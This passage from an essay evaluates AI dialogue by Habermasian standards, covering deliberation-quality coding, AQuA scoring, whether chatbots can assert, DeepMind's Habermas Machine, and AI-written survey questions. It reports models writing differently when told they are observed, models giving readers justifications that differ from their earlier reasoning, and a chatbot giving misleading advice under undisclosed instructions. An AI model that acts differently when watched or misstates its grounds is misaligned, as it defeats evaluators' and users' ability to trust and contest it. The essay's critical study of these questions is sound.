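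| Respect for demands | The same for other speakers' demands | 0–2 | 89% | 0.84 |
| Respect for counterarguments | Whether the speaker ignores, degrades, acknowledges or values them | 0–3 | 89% | 0.56 |
| Constructive politics | Whether the speaker proposes a compromise | 0–2 | 100% | – |

The justification code depends on whether the speaker connects the reason to the demand. In a 1998 House of Commons debate on women's issues, one member argued for taxing men and women separately because this would give abused women the courage to leave home. The speech got a 2 because it explained how the policy would help. A demand with no reason gets a 0, and a speaker needs two complete justifications for a 3.

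In the content category, coders use 2a for appeals to the greatest good of the greatest number and 2b for appeals to helping the least advantaged, which Steenbergen and colleagues link to Rawls's difference principle. Coders using this index, which is based on Habermas, therefore credit the substance of a Rawlsian argument but don't rank it above a utilitarian one.

To measure agreement, Steiner and Steenbergen separately coded the 56 speeches in the debate that contained a demand, before discussing their differences. They agreed on 461 of 504 judgements, or 91.5 percent. But 168 of the 504 were in categories where every speech got the same code. For instance, nobody complained of an interruption or offered a compromise. Without those 168 judgements, agreement falls to 293 of 336, or 87 percent.

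Two coders will also agree sometimes by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. For respect towards counterarguments, chance alone would produce about 76 percent agreement because most speeches had no counterargument to respond to. The observed 89 percent therefore gives a kappa of only 0.56. The same correction matters for model judges. Those that Henselmans and colleagues used agreed 89.6 percent of the time on whether a defence had failed, which would be a kappa of about 0.65 if each judge failed 18 percent of the defences.

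Steenbergen and colleagues left sincerity, which they call authenticity, out of their index because coders would have to guess what speakers really wanted. The index also does not record tone of voice, humour, whether an argument is sound, or who was kept out of the debate altogether. This last omission matters little in a parliament, where members can usually speak, but a great deal in a public consultation.

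This last omission is serious when evaluating chatbots. The advice in line 6 contains a demand (offer half) and a reason connected to it (a dispute would cost more), so it would get a 2 for justification even though the reason is false. In a parliament, an opponent might correct the speaker, but the tenant has only the chatbot. Her own questions contain no explicit demand, so coders might not score them at all. The DQI suits a model that argues for a policy in a debate better than one that gives advice.

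The DQI also has no agreed pass mark. In an article on benchmarking deliberation, Bächtiger and Lindell note that research has not produced thresholds for high and low quality. An evaluator can use the index to compare two models in the same debate, but not to determine whether the discussion is good enough.

### AQuA, an automated version

Hand coding is slow, so Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues (2024) automated a related kind of scoring in *AQuA*. It scores online comments on 20 features, including relevance, justification, questions, sarcasm and personal stories, rather than on the DQI's seven categories. For each feature, they trained an adapter, a small add-on to the language model BERT, to predict a score from 0 to 3. The training data were about 13,000 comments from the Facebook pages of German news outlets, which trained coders had already labelled.

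To decide how much each feature should count, Behrendt and colleagues used a separate set of ratings. Crowd workers had judged whether comments enriched the discussion, with nine people rating each comment and the majority deciding. For 1,742 comments that also had expert labels, the researchers calculated the correlation between each feature and the crowd's verdict. These correlations became the weights w_k. If f_k is the adapter's prediction for feature k, the raw score is

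s = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₂₀f₂₀,

which they then rescale to run from 0 to 5.

Proposing a solution has the largest weight (0.40), followed by justification (0.29). Sarcasm has the most negative weight (−0.15). But some weights are based on very little evidence. The third largest (0.21) is for remarks about another user's personal characteristics, which appeared in only one comment in the sample used for that weight. Discrimination has a slightly positive weight, based on eight comments.

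AQuA also penalizes some of the behaviour that Habermas's rules protect. Questions have a negative weight (−0.07), as do references to other users (−0.04) and to what they wrote (−0.03). Behrendt and colleagues tried AQuA on transcripts from Europolis, a discussion event where European citizens talked about migration and climate change. The three lowest scores went to questions that sought clarification. One participant asked another how far the problem of labour migration was growing, and the adapters gave the maximum of 3 for all three features. The raw score was 3 × (−0.073 − 0.038 − 0.028) = −0.42, or 0.94 after rescaling, which is lower than the 1.25 that a comment would get if the adapters detected nothing in it.

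In the conversation about the carpet, the misleading advice in line 6 would score 3.68 if the adapters found it fully relevant, factual in form, justified and constructive. If they treated line 7 as a question to another user, the tenant's well-founded suspicion there would score 1.00. A chatbot would also lose points for asking which country she lived in before advising her.

Behrendt and colleagues tested AQuA on 1,121 English comments about news articles, machine-translated into German. They counted a comment as constructive if it scored at least 2.3, and compared the results with human labels. The F1 score, which combines the share of flagged comments that are constructive with the share of constructive comments that are flagged, was about 82 out of 100. But they chose 2.3 because it worked best on those same comments, so the result is probably somewhat too high. On held-out German comments,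 the best individual adapters had F1 scores above 90, while the adapter for relevance scored only 37.

AQuA may still be useful for sorting thousands of comments, the task it was designed for. Evaluators should be more careful about using it to compare people with machines. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) uses it this way and reports that groups of models score about as well as human groups.

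### Whether a language model can vouch for anything

Everything so far treats the chatbot as a speaker that makes claims and answers challenges. For Habermas, a speaker who makes a claim vouches for it. If a language model cannot vouch for anything, scoring its validity claims may be a mistake.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that present-day models cannot even make assertions. The argument uses the idea of discursive respect. A speaker has this respect for a listener if the speaker tends to give proper weight to what the listener wants from the conversation, and acts accordingly. The argument has six steps:

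1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. To assert something, a speaker must be able to pass on knowledge in the way people do when assertion works as it should.
5. That requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. So present-day language models cannot make assertions.

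Most of the dispute is about step 2. Almotahari argues that respect within a joint project has to be returned, because otherwise one side benefits from the other's effort without doing its share. You owe a friend an apology or an explanation if you walk away while they are mid-sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab during its reply. He concludes that the chatbot had no discursive respect for you, since you would otherwise have had to return it. He suggests that models lack the necessary standing because nobody can make them feel small or damage their view of themselves.

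A critic can accept that we owe chatbots nothing and still reject the conclusion. Perhaps a system could reliably give weight to what a user wants to know even if no one could wrong it. Almotahari replies that this would not be respect, because respect creates a duty to return it. The disagreement is then about whether assertion needs respect in this demanding sense or only a reliable tendency to get things right for the listener. Some philosophers take the second view and ask why an airport announcement should stop being an assertion when a computer makes it, if passengers learn the same thing in the same way.

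Almotahari accepts that people can learn from language models. He compares them to reliable clocks: people can learn the time from a clock, although it can't promise anyone that it is right. He made his argument when GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 were current, but greater ability alone would not answer it, because it depends on vulnerability and moral standing.

Monti reaches a similar conclusion with an argument closer to Habermas's. Monti argues that chatbots lack the relations to the world that validity claims depend on. Truth concerns the objective world, rightness the social relations that speakers share, and sincerity the speaker's inner life. A chatbot also cannot question the rules it operates under. If developers ban a word, the chatbot cannot contest the ban as a participant in a discussion could.

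The part about truth is probably the easiest to challenge now, since many models can search for a document or run a program and correct their answers when the results contradict them. This gives them some access to facts outside their training data. But a chatbot is still not one of the tenants and landlords who have to live under a rule about deposits.

### Judging the conditions for the human

A defender of the checks can grant all of this and reply that the checks judge the conditions under which the human speaks. The tenant can vouch for what she writes, and she can be flattered, misled or refused an answer whether or not the chatbot is sincere. Monti's own account supports this reply, because he calls chatbots "linguistic machines" that are not partners in discourse but still influence how people understand their needs and decide what they want.

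The reply works well for most of the table, because refusal rates, hidden instructions and false claims all affect the tenant's position directly. It also works for reasons that she can assess herself. The explanation in line 4, that ordinary wear is not damage, is just as good if nobody vouches for it.

It works less well when a person needs to know why a system reached a decision. Henselmans and colleagues compared the reasoning that models produced before a verdict with the justification they then gave to the reader. For every model they could compare, the two used different types of argument in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. This may not matter to the tenant, who only needs a sound argument about carpets. But if a model had turned down her claim for housing benefit, she would need the actual grounds to appeal, and a persuasive argument written afterwards could lead her to contest the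 wrong ones.

The sincerity row also needs changing. The evaluator should look for a person or organization that can answer for what the chatbot told the tenant in line 8, instead of asking whether the chatbot meant it. In this case, the letting agency wrote the chatbot's instructions and could have disclosed them. The evaluator should direct the complaint to the agency because it can vouch for the chatbot's advice, explain its policy and apologize.

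Even with this change, the reply limits what a good score can mean. If the checks cover only the tenant's conditions, passing them shows that she was in a good position to think. A well-run library also gives her accurate information and puts no pressure on her, but she doesn't reach an agreement with it. The people affected by the norm about deposits still need to discuss it.

These checks would miss the influence of repeated wording. If a chatbot always describes a tenant's claim for a deposit as a "conflict," thousands of tenants may come to see their claims that way, though no single reply contains a falsehood or a threat. An evaluator could look for this by asking users to describe their problem before and after the conversation and comparing the words they use.

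### Different standards for different kinds of talk

The checks also need to fit the purpose of a conversation. In *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022) argue that no single standard suits everything a conversational system produces. They first distinguish between types of utterance. A statement about the weather is valid if it is true, while the validity of advice depends on whether it would achieve something the listener has reason to want. A promise is valid if the speaker keeps it, and an expression of feeling presupposes that the speaker has feelings. They are therefore wary of models that produce sentences such as "I'm so angry right now." The chatbot's assurance that it only wants to help raises the same doubt.

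They were also doubtful about promises, because the systems of the time often had no memory of earlier conversations. Some current systems can store notes and schedule tasks, so an evaluator can test a promised reminder by waiting to see whether it arrives.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel then describe ideals for three domains. Scientific conversation should aim for virtues such as accuracy, consistency and simplicity, and should keep facts apart from opinions. These virtues can conflict, as when a simple curve is easy to understand but fits the data less well than a complicated one. Standards also vary within science, so researchers trading hunches need less evidence than the author of a journal article. Scientists also make value judgements, for example when they decide how much evidence to demand before calling a chemical toxic, and a model should be able to explain such judgements when they matter.

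Democratic conversation has to let people who disagree live and make decisions together, so civility and equal standing matter more. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn against equating civility with local manners, because a hierarchical society may demand humiliating shows of deference. An evaluator should therefore check whether a model treats people as equals, and should not mark a user's angry message as a failure just because it is impolite.

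Their third domain is creative exchange, where applying the truth check can be plainly wrong. Suppose the tenant asks for a short story in which a landlord steals deposits and bribes a judge. The model makes no false claim by writing it. If she then asks whether she can use the same accusation in a letter to her real landlord, the model should tell her that she would need evidence. The evaluator has to mark where the purpose of the conversation changes and apply different checks before and after that point.

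### Whether models write differently when observed

All these checks assume that the transcripts resemble ordinary conversations. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) tested whether telling models about an observer changes how they write. They ran 100 debates in which four copies of GPT-5.2 discussed for ten rounds whether AI is conscious. They used five versions of the instructions, which differed only in their information about observation, and ran 20 debates with each.

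The main measure was the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The carpet is worn and the landlord is angry" has seven different words out of nine, for a ratio of 0.78. The researchers calculated how much this ratio changed between the first and last rounds.

| What the instructions told the models | Average rise in the ratio | Average message length (characters) |
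|---|---|---|
| University researchers are monitoring and evaluating you | 24.9% | 1,205 |
| You are being monitored and evaluated (no observer named) | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| An automated AI system is monitoring and evaluating you | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody is monitoring you | 20.6% | 1,198 |
| Researchers are your audience but are not monitoring you | 17.7% | 1,239 |

The wording of the instructions had a significant overall effect (p = 0.031). But after correction for multiple comparisons, only models monitored by researchers and models with researchers as a passive audience differed significantly from each other. Monitored models did not differ significantly from those told that nobody was watching, although this is the comparison the paper's title suggests. The experiment also did not show that the type of observer matters, since the results for the automated system did not differ significantly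 from any others.

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo also report a replication, but its results are surprisingly close to those of the first run. In three of the four conditions they repeated, the averages match to a tenth of a percentage point. Two independent averages of 20 debates each would usually differ by a point or two, given how much the debates vary, so the replication adds less confidence than it seems to.

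The researchers interpret the change in vocabulary as a functional version of Habermas's strategic action, which goes further than the evidence. People often choose different words for different audiences to be understood, which is compatible with communicative action. The models' philosophical positions were also much the same in every condition, and the researchers did not measure whether the arguments got better or more honest.

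The study still gives an evaluator a reason to keep any mention of testing out of the instructions. A stronger precaution is to run the same conversations with and without a notice that the model is being observed, and apply the checks to both sets. If the model gives in to unsupported objections in 10 percent of conversations with the notice and 30 percent without it, the 30 percent figure is the better guide to what the tenant will encounter.

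## Judging statements an AI writes for a group

Only the tenant, not her landlord, talked to the letting agency's chatbot. By contrast, the Habermas Machine, a research system from Google DeepMind, takes the written opinions of people who disagree and drafts a statement they might all endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues named it after Habermas because his theory inspired the design (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Critics have since used that theory to judge it.

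### How the Habermas Machine works

Suppose a town council wants to know what rule about worn carpets three tenants and two landlords could accept. The procedure would run as follows:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, usually with a reason.
2. A language model reads all five opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the 16 candidates, based on what that person wrote.
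4. A voting rule combines the five predicted rankings and selects a winner. The system repeats this simulated election to get several winning statements.
5. The five people rank those statements themselves, and the same voting rule selects one.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of the selected statement. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the people rank these too. Finally, they choose between the best revised statement and the original one.

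Each question takes about 15 minutes. Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022. The researchers trained the first on statements that earlier participants rated highly, and the second on those participants' rankings of statements. They chose the Schulze method, a voting rule that keeps near-identical candidates from splitting the vote. This matters because a language model asked for 16 drafts may well write the same one several times in slightly different words.

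### What the experiments found

The research had 5,734 participants, all UK adults, but only 439 of them took part in the comparison with human mediators. In each of 75 six-person groups, the researchers picked one member at random to be the mediator, gave them some training, and offered them a bonus for every statement the group liked best. The others then saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine. They preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time and the mediator's 44 percent.

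These mediators were not professionals, and their groups skipped the critique phase, the part of the procedure that most resembles a discussion, so the 56 percent figure compares only first drafts. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers controlled for length.

Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the groups, also rated the statements. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. Their ratings of how fairly the statements summarized the opinions did not differ significantly between the machine's statements and the others, although the paper's abstract describes the machine's as more "unbiased."

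In separate experiments on the critique phase, participants preferred the revised statement to the original in 64 to 68 percent of cases. People might simply favour a text they have worked on, so the researchers had 245 participants write critiques and then compare statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. Participants ranked that version's statements higher, so their criticism had improved the text.

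People's views also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured group agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group that splits 80 to 20 scores 60. This score rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share with everyone on one side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent.

To check whether reading other people's opinions would have the same effect, the researchers had 372 participants read and rate each other's opinions without a group statement. Agreement did not change. But these participants didn't discuss anything, so the researchers never compared the machine with an ordinary conversation, which would be the most interesting comparison under Habermas's theory.

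The researchers also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making it easier to enter the country as an asylum seeker rose from 39 to 51 percent. Views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no sign that groups had shifted their views because the machine's statements favored one side.

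### Majority and minority views

A system that tries to please a group could easily ignore the minority. To test for this, Tessler and colleagues used software to place every opinion and statement on a line between a clear "no" and a clear "yes" to the group's question. They worked out what mixture of majority and minority opinions would put the group statement where it was. Minorities made up 29 percent of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

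Raising the minority's weight from 0.29 to 0.36 changes the statement only slightly. If the majority's opinions sit at 0.8 on the line and the minority's at 0.2, the statement moves from about 0.63 to 0.58. A vague statement can also land near the middle without including anybody's reasons. The outside raters saw no significant difference between the machine and the human mediators in whether they included the minority's view, and thought the machine captured the majority's view better. So the machine did not exclude minority views on average, but there is little evidence that it served minorities better than an amateur mediator did.

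An average also says nothing about the worst case. Suppose the council's group has only three candidate statements:

- T: tenants never pay for wear.
- C: tenants pay only for wear beyond what the length of the tenancy explains.
- L: tenants pay for all wear.

The three tenants rank the statements T, C, L, and the two landlords rank them L, C, T. The Schulze method compares statements in pairs, and a statement that beats all the others wins. T wins because it beats both C and L by three votes to two, even though both landlords rank it last and nobody ranks C last.

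*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) argues that minorities need guaranteed influence in every deliberation, and proposes a standard called the proportional veto core. Roughly, any set of people can veto a share of the candidate statements that matches their share of the group. The landlords are 40 percent of the group, and 40 percent of three statements rounds down to one, so they can veto T. The tenants can also veto one statement and would choose L, which leaves C. The machine's real drafts draw on everyone's opinions, so probably few are as one-sided as T. But a council that wants to call the result common ground has good reason to prefer a voting rule with this guarantee.

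### What the discourse principle asks for

A fairer voting rule would still only select a text. The discourse principle requires agreement that people could give "in their capacity as participants in a practical discourse" (quoted in Blunden, 2003). A person who ranks one statement above another has not necessarily agreed to either. High endorsement ratings come closer to such agreement, but people can give them without having heard any argument against the statement.

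A statement may also affect people who weren't asked to endorse it. One of the questions was whether to lower the voting age to 16, but all the participants were adults, so no 16-year-old had a say. Matching the assembly to the population doesn't solve this, because a sample can have the right mix of ages and regions and still include no prisoners or asylum seekers.

Alessandro Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but argues that a machine for generating consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement, moral inclusivity and the kind of rationality it assumes. He links these problems to practical autonomy, broadly people's ability to decide for themselves what they ought to do. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, takes Volpe to mean that people lose some of this autonomy if they can't contest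 how the system represents them.

The carpet example shows why the nature of an agreement might matter. Suppose the final statement is that tenants should pay for "unreasonable" wear. A landlord endorses it because he thinks six years of bare patches are unreasonable, and a tenant does so because she is sure they are not. Both give it 6 out of 7, but their dispute remains unresolved. Training a model to win endorsement could reward this kind of vague wording.

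Inclusion can fail when a model mispredicts what a participant wants, as well as when people are left out. The tenant who reads little English might write only "Carpet old. Not fair I pay." The second model has to predict from those six words how he would rank 16 paragraphs, and it may do this badly if the people in its training data wrote differently. His predicted vote counts as much as everyone else's but may not match the vote he would have cast. He can rank the final few statements himself, but the one he would have liked may already have been eliminated.

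### Palomo Hernández's objections

The political theorist Nicolás Palomo Hernández objects in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) that participants never argue with each other. They write twice and evaluate statements twice, always alone. If a landlord writes that careful tenants put down rugs, no tenant can ask him why that should be their job.

The critique phase partly addresses this problem, because participants can object to the group's statement and the next draft may change. But Habermas's rules call for a reply to each objection, and a new draft doesn't provide one. If the revised statement doesn't reflect an objection, the participant who raised it doesn't find out whether the others rejected it, misunderstood it or never saw it.

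Palomo Hernández also objects that the machine takes people's preferences as given, while deliberation should let them work out what their preferences ought to be. Part of his evidence comes from a 2022 predecessor that chose the statement with the highest average predicted agreement. The 2024 version combines rankings, so his charge that it adds up preferences like a utilitarian no longer quite fits. His deeper objection still applies, because the second model rates each draft by what people have already written. A statement they would accept only after hearing a new argument will probably lose the simulated election.

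People did change their minds during the experiments, which might seem to refute him. He replies that the machine caused this by presenting a probable agreement, since people exchanged no arguments that could explain it. That goes too far, because a group statement can contain other people's reasons, and a reader can find them convincing. Tessler and colleagues also found that people who saw more majority-leaning statements were no more likely to move towards the majority, which counts against simple repetition as the cause. But they didn't record which reasons changed anyone's mind, so there is little direct evidence that either the reasons or the appearance of agreement persuaded people.

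Palomo Hernández's most important objection is to the idea, which Tessler and colleagues credit to Habermas, that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. He thinks this mistakes a presupposition of deliberation for its goal. Two doctors who argue about a diagnosis both assume that the evidence could persuade either of them, or there would be no point in arguing. They can end their shift still disagreeing without having failed, but they would have failed if they had picked a diagnosis because it was the one they could both sign.

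Habermas said in a 2022 article that consensus was "unattainable," and he held that the result of any deliberation stays open to challenge, but the machine always returns a winning statement. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* similarly complains that the designers decided in advance that the aim of democracy is consensus and then treated convergence as proof of success. This is a little unfair, because the researchers trained the machine to win endorsement and measured changes in people's views separately. The researchers' reading of Habermas also has some basis. In 1981 he called reaching understanding the inherent *telos*, or purpose, of speech, and some scholars criticize him for giving consensus too much importance.

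(Palomo Hernández objects, too, that a language model wrote the questions, but he accepts that groups could use the machine on questions of their own.)

### The case for the machine

The best reply comes from an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University by Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2025), some of whom built the machine. They use "common ground" in a sense borrowed from linguistics, to mean what people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing it deeply. A statement of common ground could be that the group agrees tenants shouldn't pay for ordinary wear, but disagrees about what is ordinary after six years. The dispute would stay open, and the council would know what to discuss next.

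That answers much of the objection about goals, at least in principle, because a machine that can report disagreement accurately doesn't have to invent agreement. But the essay describes the statements in the 2024 experiments as mostly expressing shared values, in the form "We believe." An evaluator would need to check whether the machine still describes a deep disagreement plainly when a vaguer statement would win more endorsement. The essay acknowledges that the pressure to win endorsement could produce short, bland statements in very large groups.

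Privacy may be the machine's strongest advantage by Habermas's standard. At a public meeting, the tenant might have to contradict the landlord who decides whether to renew her lease. That discussion could satisfy the rule that people talk to each other while breaking the rule against coercion. If she writes privately, she can object without the landlord knowing who objected. In surveys after the experiments, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view, and usually felt that they had influenced the result.

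The essay notes that people who never meet lose a chance to build trust and empathy. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* goes further, warning of an "illusion of consensus" because the researchers didn't test whether participants came to understand one another. Participants often reported learning about other viewpoints, but an evaluator could test this more directly by asking each tenant to explain a landlord's position and having the landlord mark the answer.

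Habermas wanted discussions to include everyone who could make a relevant contribution, but no human mediator can combine a thousand opinions in an afternoon. The essay proposes splitting 1,000 residents into 100 groups of ten. The machine would write a statement for each group, combine these into ten statements, and combine those into one. Residents could inspect the statements at every level.

This would bring in more of the people affected, but it could hide a minority's view. If 100 of the 1,000 residents share a view and are spread evenly, each group has one of them. If the machine leaves out the lone dissenter in most groups, almost nothing of that view will reach the next level, even though a tenth of the residents hold it. The organizers could reduce this risk by passing on unresolved objections with each statement.

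Some people would also avoid a deliberation facilitated by AI. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany in which respondents were less willing to join one, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. Even willing participants have limited time to read and write. *Habermolt* (2026) addresses this limit with AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. That would save time, but it moves further from the discourse principle because predictions of people would take part instead of the people themselves.

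The essay's defence works best if people treat the machine's statement as a proposal that they can criticize, change or reject, which is how Tessler and colleagues say they intend it. The council could reasonably use the machine to prepare a meeting of tenants and landlords. But if the statement is material for a discussion, approving it cannot replace that discussion, and a high approval rate doesn't show that the norm in it is valid.

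### What a test of the theory would record

The experiments provide good evidence about approval. The table compares their findings with what an evaluator would need to record to apply the discourse principle.

| Finding | What it supports | What the principle also requires | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% preferred the machine's statement | It was the better of two drafts | Each person could accept the norm itself | Whether each person accepts the norm, and why |
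| Critiques led to better-liked statements | Criticism improved the text | Objections get an answer | Whether the revision adopts, answers or drops each critique |
| Group agreement rose by eight points | Views moved closer together | Reasons moved them | Which reasons people cite, and whether they hold up against objections |
| Minority weight rose from 0.29 to 0.36 | The average statement moved towards the minority | Minorities can contest the result | Challenges and vetoes, and what happened to them |
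| 200 people matched the population | The results are not limited to crowd workers | Everyone affected can take part | Which affected groups were absent |

Zaghouani proposes a way to collect some of this, as a design that others can test. The system would link each clause of a statement to the opinions that probably shaped it. Since a clause may resemble an opinion by coincidence, the system would also rewrite the statement without that opinion. If the phrase "allowing for the length of the tenancy" appears in 18 of 20 drafts written with one tenant's opinion and in 5 of 20 written without it, her opinion very likely influenced the text. If the phrase instead appears in 17 of the 20 drafts written without her opinion, it probably didn't.

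Zaghouani also suggests a score for important critiques that a statement leaves out. For each critique x, let w be its importance and m its similarity to the closest clause in the statement, from 0 to 1. The score is

Erasure = sum of w(1 − m) over all important critiques.

If two critiques each have an importance of 1, and their closest matches have similarities of 0.9 and 0.3, the score is 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8, most of it from the second critique. The evaluator should then read that critique, because similarity software can give a high score to two sentences that say opposite things about who should pay. Participants could also flag any clause that misrepresents them, and people would have to ratify a statement before it became final, with the right to veto it.

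These records would show how the machine treated what people wrote, but the tenants and landlords would still not have answered each other. An evaluator could add an exchange between them after the final statement. Each person would see the most serious objection to the statement, with the objector's reasons, and could question the objector before deciding again whether to accept the norm. A second set of groups would decide twice without any exchange, to show how much people change their answers anyway.

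Suppose all five people accept the carpet rule at first. Then the tenant who reads little English explains that he can't prove what the carpet looked like when he moved in, and only three still accept it. The second count is closer to what Habermas had in mind than the first, which measured approval of a text. It still wouldn't be conclusive because, as Flechtner argues, approval doesn't show that people share the reasoning behind it. But the council would know that the rule needs a provision about evidence, which an average endorsement of 6 out of 7 would not have shown.

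## Judging questions an AI generates

Before the council can hold its meeting of tenants and landlords, someone has to decide what to ask them. If a language model writes the questions, the checks on answers and conversations have little to assess, because a question contains few claims and rarely comes with reasons. But a question limits how people can reply, especially on a survey form, where they can only choose from the listed answers.

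An evaluator should judge the wording of each question separately from which questions are on the list, because a list can include a person's concern and still treat that person unfairly. For example, "Why do so many tenants fail to record the condition of their carpets?" covers the problem of a tenant who can't prove what his carpet looked like when he moved in, but its wording implies that the problem is his fault.

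### Three checks on wording

Two checks follow from Alexy's rules, which let people question any assertion and introduce their own. The first is whether a respondent can reject the question's premise. The question about recording the condition of carpets assumes that this was the tenants' job and that many fail to do it. A tenant could object to this in a conversation, but on a form that offers reasons to tick, such as "too busy" and "didn't know how," every answer accepts the premise. To check for this, the evaluator writes down what has to be true for the question to make sense, then looks for an answer that denies it.

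Almost every question assumes something. "How did you hear about this meeting?" assumes that the person heard about it, and nobody objects to that. An evaluator should count a premise against a question only if some of the people affected would dispute it.

The second check is whether the answer choices leave out a position. The evaluator collects positions that people hold, for instance from letters to the council, and tries to record each one on the form. A landlord who thinks that liability depends on the carpet's age can't say so if the only choices are "yes" and "no." An "other" box helps only if somebody reads the responses.

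A third check, based on Rawls's veil, is whether you would accept the question's wording if you didn't know which side you were on. This is hard to judge by introspection, because a loaded phrase sounds neutral to someone who agrees with it. It helps to write a mirror image of the question that favours the other side just as much. Anyone who would object to the mirror image has a reason to object to the original. Some fair questions have no sensible mirror image, though, because landlords and tenants are in different positions (the landlord owns the carpet, for example).

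### Rewriting a loaded question

Suppose a model drafts this question for the council's survey, with "yes" and "no" as the only answers: "Don't you agree that landlords need protection from careless tenants who ruin their carpets?"

The question fails all three checks. Someone who thinks that worn carpets are usually nobody's fault can't say so, because both answers assume that tenants are careless. Neither answer fits someone who would protect landlords against burns but not against ordinary wear. Few landlords would accept as neutral a question slanted the other way, such as "Don't you agree that tenants need protection from greedy landlords who pocket their deposits?"

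A question's opening words also cause problems. People tend to endorse whatever a question asserts, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias, perhaps because they don't want to contradict the apparent authority behind a questionnaire. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also points out that with phrases such as "don't you agree", it isn't always clear whether "yes" means agreement.

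A better version would describe a case and leave the judgement to the respondent: "A tenant moves out after six years. The living-room carpet has worn thin but has no stains or burns. Who, if anyone, should pay towards a new one?" The answer options could be the tenant, the landlord, both, nobody, something else, and don't know, with the landlord listed first on half the forms. Without "if anyone", the question would imply that someone has to pay.

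A landlord could still object that the council has chosen a case that favours tenants. The facts in the question are relevant, so removing them would only make it vague. A better fix would be to add a second case, such as a two-year-old carpet with an iron burn. Someone who didn't know whether they were the landlord or the tenant would want the council to hear about both.

Two wordings can pass all three checks and still get different answers. The council can test for this by showing each wording to a different group of 200 people chosen at random. If 62 percent of one group and 48 percent of the other say the landlord should pay, the wording has shifted the result by 14 points (95% interval 4 to 24). The experiment wouldn't show which wording is fairer, but it would give the council a reason not to rely on either figure alone.

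### Bias in AI-written questions

An obvious way to fix a loaded question is to have another model revise it. Adhikari, Weber and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires*, using statements about political trust that GPT-4o had written for Americans to agree or disagree with. GPT-4o then played an interviewer and 50 invented respondents. A reviewer model read the transcripts, looked for biased, leading or confusing statements, and proposed changes to ten of them.

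Thirteen experts thought the changes made the statements worse. On a five-point scale, their average rating for bias rose from 2.83 to 3.13, and for clarity it fell from 3.61 to 2.95. The 238 online participants saw no difference in bias, but they rated both versions at about 3.5, more biased than the experts did.

The new wordings show what went wrong. One statement originally claimed that Congress "acts in the best interests of the citizens." The revision claimed that it "consistently prioritizes citizens' best interests over political agendas," which adds a conflict the original didn't mention. Another statement expressed confidence that Congress would address pressing issues, and its revision began "I hold a cautious optimism." A person with complete confidence in Congress and a person with none could both disagree with that, so their answers would look the same. The reviewer model had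 proposed this change because an invented respondent was unsure what to think, but that uncertainty wasn't a fault in the wording, and a "don't know" option would have been enough.

Adhikari and colleagues got a slightly better result when they used the same method to adapt an American climate survey for South Africa. The reviewer model changed only 5 of 30 questions. The 118 South Africans who rated the new versions found them a little less biased (2.51 instead of 2.58), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

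No one can check questions in advance when a model makes them up during an interview. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Kaiyrbekov and colleagues in which AI phone interviewers left fewer questions unanswered than web forms did, but brought a higher risk of leading questions. *SparkMe* (Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang, 2026) found less cause for concern. Two AI systems interviewed 70 workers about how they used AI in their jobs, and a model judge scored the questions for signs of leading, such as built-in assumptions or new content. The systems averaged 2.96 and 2.97 out of 3, and only five questions got the lowest score.

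Five human experts who read 20 of the transcripts were less impressed. They rated how well the interviewers avoided imposing their own assumptions, and the two systems averaged 3.75 and 4.20 out of 5. The experts also remarked that one system sometimes asked long, heavily framed questions with several parts. A near-perfect score from a model judge is therefore weak evidence that questions are neutral. The judge's choice of bad examples is also debatable. One of its five examples was "Why do you feel that none of your tasks are suitable for automation?" This question is loaded if the interviewer invented the premise but fair if the worker had just said it, so an evaluator has to read the previous answer to know.

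Giving people a way to refuse a question is a simple safeguard. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 students to a text interview with a person or a small language model. Both kinds of interviewer had instructions to avoid leading questions, and the chat window had a skip button. Students skipped 22 questions, all from the AI. The AI asked more than twice as many questions as the human interviewers, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. Students skipped about 3 percent of the AI's questions, and at that rate they would have skipped about ten of the human interviewers' questions.

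Perhaps the students found it easier to refuse a machine, which would be useful if we want people to reject bad premises. Or perhaps the AI asked worse questions. A skip doesn't record the reason, so an evaluator would learn more from a button marked "I disagree with the question."

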